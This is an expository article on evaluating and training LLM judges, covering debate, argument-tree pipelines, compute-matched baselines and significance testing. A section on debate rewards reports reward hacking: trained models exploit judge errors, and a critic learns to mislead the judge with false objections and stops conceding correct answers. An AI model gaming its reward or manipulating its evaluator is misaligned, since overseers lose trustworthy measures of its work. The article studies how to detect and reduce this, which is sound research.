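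No threshold helps much when the first judge is confident and wrong. Among RM-Bench pairs that JEV judged with at least 0.9 confidence, it was wrong on 7.9% of those where the wrong answer was more elaborately written and 1.5% of those where the right answer was. Argument pipelines with capable generators run the same risk. A cascade also can't fix mistakes that both judges make. On the full JudgeBench set, GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 mistakes.

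### Debate verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the rewarded kinds more likely. When a judge supplies the reward, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Wrongful approvals do more damage than wrongful rejections, which, as Elasky and colleagues note, only withhold reward from good answers. With the judge from the earlier calculation, 41% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

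Debate might improve the reward by giving the judge reasons to reject bad answers. An early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points, with no such gain from training consultants. The debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment didn't test whether debate teaches a model to produce better answers of its own.

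Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate condition, the model wrote a solution, a second copy criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. Training updated the same model in both roles.

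The table shows the highest accuracy that the solver reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on correct answers:

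(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so both judge-trained models outperformed it. The debate-trained model did so by eight points, about two of which came from the critique.

The results after the peak may matter more. When the judge read only the solutions, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable on tasks without an answer key, where nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

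The two-point difference in peak accuracy comes from three runs without debate and four with it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning might itself delay a decline, so the critique may not explain the whole difference.

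Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate with long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Instructions were less effective. When one version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding lowered its reward. The critics that helped judges in the tests by Elasky and colleagues had no such incentive, so those results may not hold after training.

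Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A second speech from the solver then raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a single critique. The extra speech did not help the normal judge, much as rebuttals had made no measurable difference at test time.

Changing the form of the judgment did not solve the problem. Accuracy and reward diverged sooner when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. Zhang and colleagues also found no improvement over their ordinary training method when they combined seven scores, for qualities such as logic and factual support, into one training reward.

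At deployment, the system keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may sometimes argue unfairly, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. They still consider the critic's attempts to manipulate the judge a major drawback.

A concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues discuss trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, many of which the model could already solve. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. The solver learns from differences in reward, so it can improve even while the judge rejects many correct answers, as long as correct answers earn more than wrong ones on average.

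## Finding where accuracy is lost, and recovering it

When a pipeline does worse than its judge, the cause may be the arguments, the scores, the formula or an unfair comparison. A designer can tell these apart by changing one part at a time and rerunning the same claims.

| Change | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the judge directly, with as much compute as the pipeline uses | The judge alone does at least as well | The arguments add no accuracy |
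| Give every argument the same score | Accuracy hardly falls | The judge's scores contribute little |
| Replace the judge, keep the arguments | Accuracy rises | The old judge's scores were a weak point |
| Replace the generator, keep the judge | Accuracy rises | The old arguments were a weak point |
| Let the judge score the claim instead of fixing it at 0.5 | Accuracy rises | The argument scores leave out what the judge knows |
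| Swap the order of the arguments, or the debaters' sides | Verdicts change | Position bias, or debaters of unequal skill |

It makes sense to test the judge before the generator, because a fault late in a pipeline can hide an improvement made earlier. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, found this in an investment program with no language model. Giving its forecasting module perfect information about the state of the market made no clear difference, because the module's forecasts kept only 29% of the true difference between good markets and crises. Bypassing the module recovered the lost value. Alzahrani therefore counts an improvement from replacing a component as evidence of a bottleneck, but treats a lack of improvement as inconclusive. Similarly, better arguments in an argument tree can't help much if the judge gives every argument nearly the same score.

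In 2026, Freedman and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to score arguments, and their experiments include several of these tests. In their system, called inference-time argumentation, Qwen writes as many arguments as it judges convincing, and the claim starts with a strength of 0.5. The system labels the claim True if its final strength is at least 2/3, False if it is at most 1/3, and Uncertain otherwise.

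The researchers used two test sets. TFU has 750 claims, split evenly among three labels. AVeriTeC has 1,746 real-world claims, most of them false, so the researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each label. Guessing gives about 33% on either set.

| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5 | 45.4 |
| Direct answer, trained on correct labels | 65.9 | 44.6 |
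| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| Tree, every argument scored 0.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Tree, prompted scores | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Tree, trained generator, prompted scores | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| Tree, trained judge | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| Tree, trained generator and trained judge | 66.8 | 45.8 |

### Comparing two systems on the same claims

Each test gives two sets of verdicts on the same claims, so the designer should compare them claim by claim. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for this. For example, if the judge alone gets 400 of 500 claims right and the pipeline gets 385, the pipeline is three percentage points less accurate.

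| | Pipeline right | Pipeline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone right | 350 | 50 |
| Judge alone wrong | 35 | 65 |

The test uses only the 85 claims that exactly one system got right. If the two were equally accurate, each of these claims would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b = 50 and c = 35,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 14² / 85 ≈ 2.3.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this shortfall could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .13). If the two counts were 20 and 5, the shortfall would still be three points, but χ² would be 14² / 25 ≈ 7.8 and p about .005.

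When the systems differ on fewer than 25 claims, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the coin-toss probability exactly instead. It also gives an interval for the difference, which helps because a non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are equal. In the example with 50 and 35, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the true shortfall could be zero or quite large.

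Running six tests instead of one also makes a false positive more likely. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) applied it to 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two judge families. Only two were still significant, both for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B.

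On TFU, the trained judge's tree got 32 more claims right than the untrained direct answer. By McNemar's test, that lead is significant if exactly one of the two systems was right on at most 250 claims, which is plausible. The tree's lead over the best direct system is 14 claims, which would be significant only if exactly one of those two was right on at most 43. Two systems that work so differently probably disagree more often than that, but Freedman and colleagues don't report the counts. McNemar's test gives every claim the same weight, so it doesn't suit balanced accuracy. For AVeriTeC, a designer could instead repeatedly resample the claims and recalculate the difference.

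### A fair direct baseline

A single direct answer usually uses less compute than a pipeline. If it is at least as accurate, the designer can conclude, without matching compute, that the pipeline adds no accuracy. If the pipeline is more accurate, the extra compute could be the reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the general rule that a baseline using no more compute than the pipeline can rule out a gain, but only one using at least as much can confirm it. Across nine published studies, multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of these, they did not beat repeated sampling.

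The usual way to give a judge more compute is to take a majority vote over repeated answers. Matching the number of calls isn't enough for a debate, because debaters also read each other's messages. If each of K debaters reads only the others' messages from the previous round, a debate of T rounds uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. With three debaters, three rounds and r = 0.5, that is 9 + 6 = 15 answers. The nine votes that matched or beat three-by-three debates in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* therefore probably used fewer tokens than the debates, which strengthens the case against debate there.

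*MADIAVE* (2025) reports that debate beat voting at inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state. A debate between two copies of GPT-4o scored 87.9%, and a vote over the same number of calls scored 86.7%. But the debate processed more text, so under the PACE rule the extra tokens could still explain the lead.

A longer single answer is another fair baseline for debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a Qwen model told to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer scored 66.7% on a hard knowledge test, using 619 tokens. Debate scored 60.7% and used 17,401 tokens.

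The wording of the baseline prompt matters too, as it did for consultancy in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

Before attributing errors to the judge, a designer should check how often the program failed to read its answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), this happened with about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts, but almost never once the judge had to use a fixed output format. How the program handles unreadable answers can also distort the comparison. The argumentation study counts Qwen's unreadable direct answers as Uncertain, which is the correct label for a third of TFU. In Yang and colleagues' debates, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points during those debates, but the researchers decline to attribute the gain to the discussion.

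### When every argument gets the same score

If every argument scores 0.5, only the number of arguments on each side can affect the verdict. With the thresholds in the Qwen experiment, the tree labels a claim True if it has at least one supporter and no attackers, or at least three supporters and one attacker. It labels the claim False if those counts are reversed. A claim with two or more arguments on each side is always Uncertain.

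Qwen's scores beat this counting rule by only 3.0 points on TFU and 0.1 on AVeriTeC, and the tree remained about five points less accurate than the direct answer on both. Most of the tree's accuracy above guessing therefore came from which arguments the generator wrote. When Freedman and colleagues repeated the test with another small model, Gemma-4-E4B, its scores added 8.8 points on TFU but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on AVeriTeC.

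If scores add little, the designer should look at how they are distributed. They may cluster too tightly to change many verdicts, which can happen when the prompt encourages middling scores, as Jin and colleagues' prompt does. Comparing arguments in pairs may then help. When Llama 3.3 70B judged small generators' arguments, the comparisons that Wadhwa and colleagues introduced added 3.7 points on average. If the scores vary widely and still add nothing, they probably reflect something unrelated to whether the claim is true.

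Constant scores are less useful in a tree with one argument on each side, because every claim then stays at 0.5 and gets the default label. A designer can instead shuffle the judge's scores between claims. If accuracy barely falls, the scores weren't contributing much.

### Replacing the judge or the generator

Freedman and colleagues changed the judge but kept Qwen's arguments fixed, which allows a paired comparison. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on TFU and 5.4 on AVeriTeC, so the prompted scores were a weak point on both.

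A newer or larger judge may not produce such a gain. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models. A new judge may also be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found that design choices rarely changed accuracy, but switching models could shift leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. In a tree, such a shift can push claims across a fixed threshold, so the designer should retune the threshold on separate claims before rejecting the new judge. Retuning changed the trained judge's accuracy by only 0.1 points on each set, so the threshold wasn't the problem.

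Replacing the generator shows how much the same judge would gain from better arguments. In the ART tests, better arguments recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. If neither replacement helps, the formula may be discarding the improvement, or the new model may be no better at the task.

Finding the weak part doesn't show how to repair it. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a customer-service agent with four language-model steps. They replaced each step's output with a better one and found that the step that chooses the next tool was the main source of failures. But when they added five examples of corrected mistakes to that step's prompt, two of the three models they tested did worse. Adding such examples to the earlier step that rewrites the customer's request gave better results with all three. Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps adapt to the usual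 errors of earlier ones, so a partial correction can disrupt them.

### Using more of what the judge knows

Letting the judge score the claim raised MArgE's accuracy by about 13 points. A designer can test whether the arguments contributed by also applying the threshold to the claim's score alone. If the accuracy is the same, the arguments may explain the verdict but don't make it more accurate. Freedman and colleagues always fixed the claim's score at 0.5 in the 2026 experiments, so nobody knows whether letting their trained judge score it would help.

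Another option is to let a model review the separate judgments before they determine the result. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks a mathematical proof block by block. A final step decides which reported errors are real and looks for missed ones. When the researchers told this step to accept every report as true, the system did worse than a plain judge reading the proof, even though the reports themselves had not changed. An aggregation rule also accepts every score it receives, so it cannot correct a bad one.

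The order of two arguments can change even a fairly strong judge's verdict. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0%. In a debate, the designer should also swap the debaters' sides, because the assignment of sides strongly affected GPT-4o mini's accuracy as a judge. If a critic doesn't help, the designer can check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone and whether the judge tests the critic's objections.

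### Training a judge through the formula

Freedman and colleagues trained their judge mainly on correct verdicts, with no labels for which arguments were good. The judge is Qwen3-8B with a small added network that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt into a number from 0 to 1. The prompt gives the claim, the argument and which side the argument takes. Training has two phases.

In the first phase, the researchers freeze the language model and train only the small network to reproduce the scores that Qwen gives when prompted. This gives the second phase a sensible starting point but hardly changes accuracy, which was 58.8% on TFU afterward.

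In the second phase, training adjusts the language model as well, using these steps for each training claim:

1. The judge scores every argument for and against the claim.
2. DF-QuAD combines the scores into the claim's strength.
3. The program compares that strength with a target of 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one. The error is the squared difference.
4. The program calculates how a small change in each score would affect the error, then adjusts the judge to reduce it. This is possible because DF-QuAD is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how its output responds to each input.

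Suppose a true claim has one supporter scored at 0.6 and one attacker scored at 0.7. The claim's strength is 0.45, and the error is (1 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.30. Raising the supporter's score to 0.7 or lowering the attacker's to 0.6 would lift the strength to 0.50 and cut the error to 0.25. Training therefore pushes the supporter's score up and the attacker's down.

When a side has several arguments, a small change in one score changes the claim's strength by that amount times

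0.5 × the product of (1 − v) over the other arguments on that side,

where v is each argument's score. With supporters at 0.9 and 0.6, this factor is 0.20 for the argument at 0.9 and 0.05 for the one at 0.6. An argument that already has a high score therefore has the most influence on training.

The best judge by this method learned from arguments that GPT-5 wrote for 499 claims. Freedman and colleagues selected it using separate validation claims, not its test results. Its tree beat every direct baseline on TFU, but on AVeriTeC it scored 2.5 points below a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on direct answers.

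The TFU result may partly reflect how the researchers built the set. Its true and false claims come from StrategyClaim, while its uncertain ones come from a collection of controversial statements, such as the claim that robots in manufacturing improve product quality. In the training data, the uncertain claims also came from a different source than the true and false ones. A judge could therefore gain accuracy by recognising the kind of claim that tends to be uncertain. The smaller gain on AVeriTeC is less open to this objection because its claims all come from one collection, whichever of the three labels they have.

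The method helped Gemma less. The best of the trained judges for each set raised Gemma's accuracy from 49.2% to 51.7% on TFU and from 36.4% to 40.4% on AVeriTeC. Gemma was still more accurate when it answered directly, at 52.4% and 44.4%. The recipe that worked best for Qwen on TFU gave Gemma no improvement over prompted scores on that set.

### Better verdicts from worse rankings

The trained judge with the best TFU verdicts ranked arguments less well than the prompted scores did (rank correlation 0.709 versus 0.878). For this test, GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments for the same side of a claim, in descending order of quality, and the researchers kept only the sets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice put in the same order.

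The training method is a likely explanation. It raises the score of every argument that supports a true claim, even a poor argument, and lowers the score of every argument that attacks it, even a reasonable one. In the extreme case, a judge could give 1 to every argument for the side it favors and 0 to every other argument. The tree would then reproduce the judge's own opinion wherever that side had an argument, and the shortfall would almost vanish. The trained judge is far from this extreme, because it can still rank arguments on the same side, which would be impossible if they all had the same score.

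The researchers also trained judges with two extra objectives. One penalised a judge unless it scored the better argument at least 0.1 above the worse one, and the other penalised it for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument.

| Judge | Ranking | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen | 0.878 | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Trained on Qwen's arguments | 0.525 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Same, with the extra objectives | 0.944 | 59.0 | 47.1 |
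| Trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.709 | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| Same, with the extra objectives | 0.921 | 58.4 | 46.6 |

The extra objectives removed the whole gain on TFU for the judge trained on GPT-5's arguments, but they didn't hurt accuracy in general. On AVeriTeC, the two judges with the best rankings also gave the best verdicts. On TFU, the GPT-5 version retrained with quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD scored 68.1% without the extra objectives and 68.0% with them. The loss under DF-QuAD may come from the formula, or from chance in training, which the published confidence intervals don't cover.

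A judge's skill at ranking arguments is therefore a poor predictor of how accurate its verdicts are, so a designer needs to test both. If people will read the scores as assessments of the arguments, a judge that ranks them well may be preferable even if its verdicts are somewhat less accurate.

### Training the generator as well

To train the generator, Freedman and colleagues had it write two sets of arguments for each training claim. A fixed judge scored them, and the formula computed the claim's strength. The reward was 100 for a correct verdict and was lower the further the strength was from the correct range. Training then made the generator more likely to write the arguments with the higher reward.

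The trained generator improved accuracy slightly on both sets with prompted scores, but with the best trained judge, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on TFU and 0.2 on AVeriTeC. These losses are too small to show that training the generator did harm, but the training brought no further gain.

Freedman and colleagues suggest a mismatch between the judge, which was trained on one set of arguments and then stayed fixed, and the generator, whose style kept changing. They propose training the two together or in turns. However, the best judge was trained on GPT-5's arguments and still worked well on Qwen's, so a change of writer alone doesn't seem to be a problem. Another possible reason is that the generator had little to learn from, since it made only two attempts per claim and learns nothing when both receive the same reward.

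### Whether scores match a model's own choices

An argument tree assumes that a model's scores for separate considerations reflect how much each one matters. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this assumption on choices between two options, each better than the other in at least one respect. One example was a choice between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. They tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning.

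They first fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices to estimate how much weight each attribute carried. The regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally, so the models had fairly consistent priorities.

In a separate conversation, the same model scored how decisive each difference between the options was, from 0 to 1. The researchers added up the scores for each option and took the one with the higher total. That option matched the regression's predicted choice 76.7% of the time. But the attribute with the highest score was the most important one in the regression only 61.3% of the time. Asking the model to name the most important attribute did about as well, at 61.0%.

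In some of these mismatches, two attributes mattered almost equally. In the quarter of cases where one attribute led most clearly, the scores pointed to a different one 18.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% in the quarter where the lead was narrowest.

The researchers also removed attributes from the problem to see which ones affected the choice. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one the regression identified, removing the regression's attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36.0% of the time. A designer could adapt this test by showing the judge all the arguments, asking for a verdict, and then deleting the argument with the highest score. If deleting a low-scoring argument changes the verdict more often than deleting the highest-scoring one, the scores poorly reflect which arguments affect the verdict.

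Score-based choices can be more repeatable than direct choices but less faithful. When Freedman and Toni varied the order of the options and attributes and repeated each prompt, two score-based choices on the same problem agreed 83.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% for direct choices. But the most common score-based choice matched the regression on only 73.8% of problems, compared with 87.0% for the most common direct choice.

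In three of the eight model settings, the judge also gave positive scores to more than 87% of the attributes on which the two options were equal. Such attributes can't favour either option, so the scores partly reflected how important an attribute is in general. A judge of arguments could similarly overrate a point that is about an important subject but barely bears on the claim.

The mismatch can appear even when a model gives its scores and its verdict in the same reply. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges compare chatbot answers on five criteria and then overall. The criterion scores left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's overall verdicts, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. These judges are older models, and some of the unexplained variation may be random noise, but a formula combining their criterion scores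 would often have reached a different verdict from theirs.
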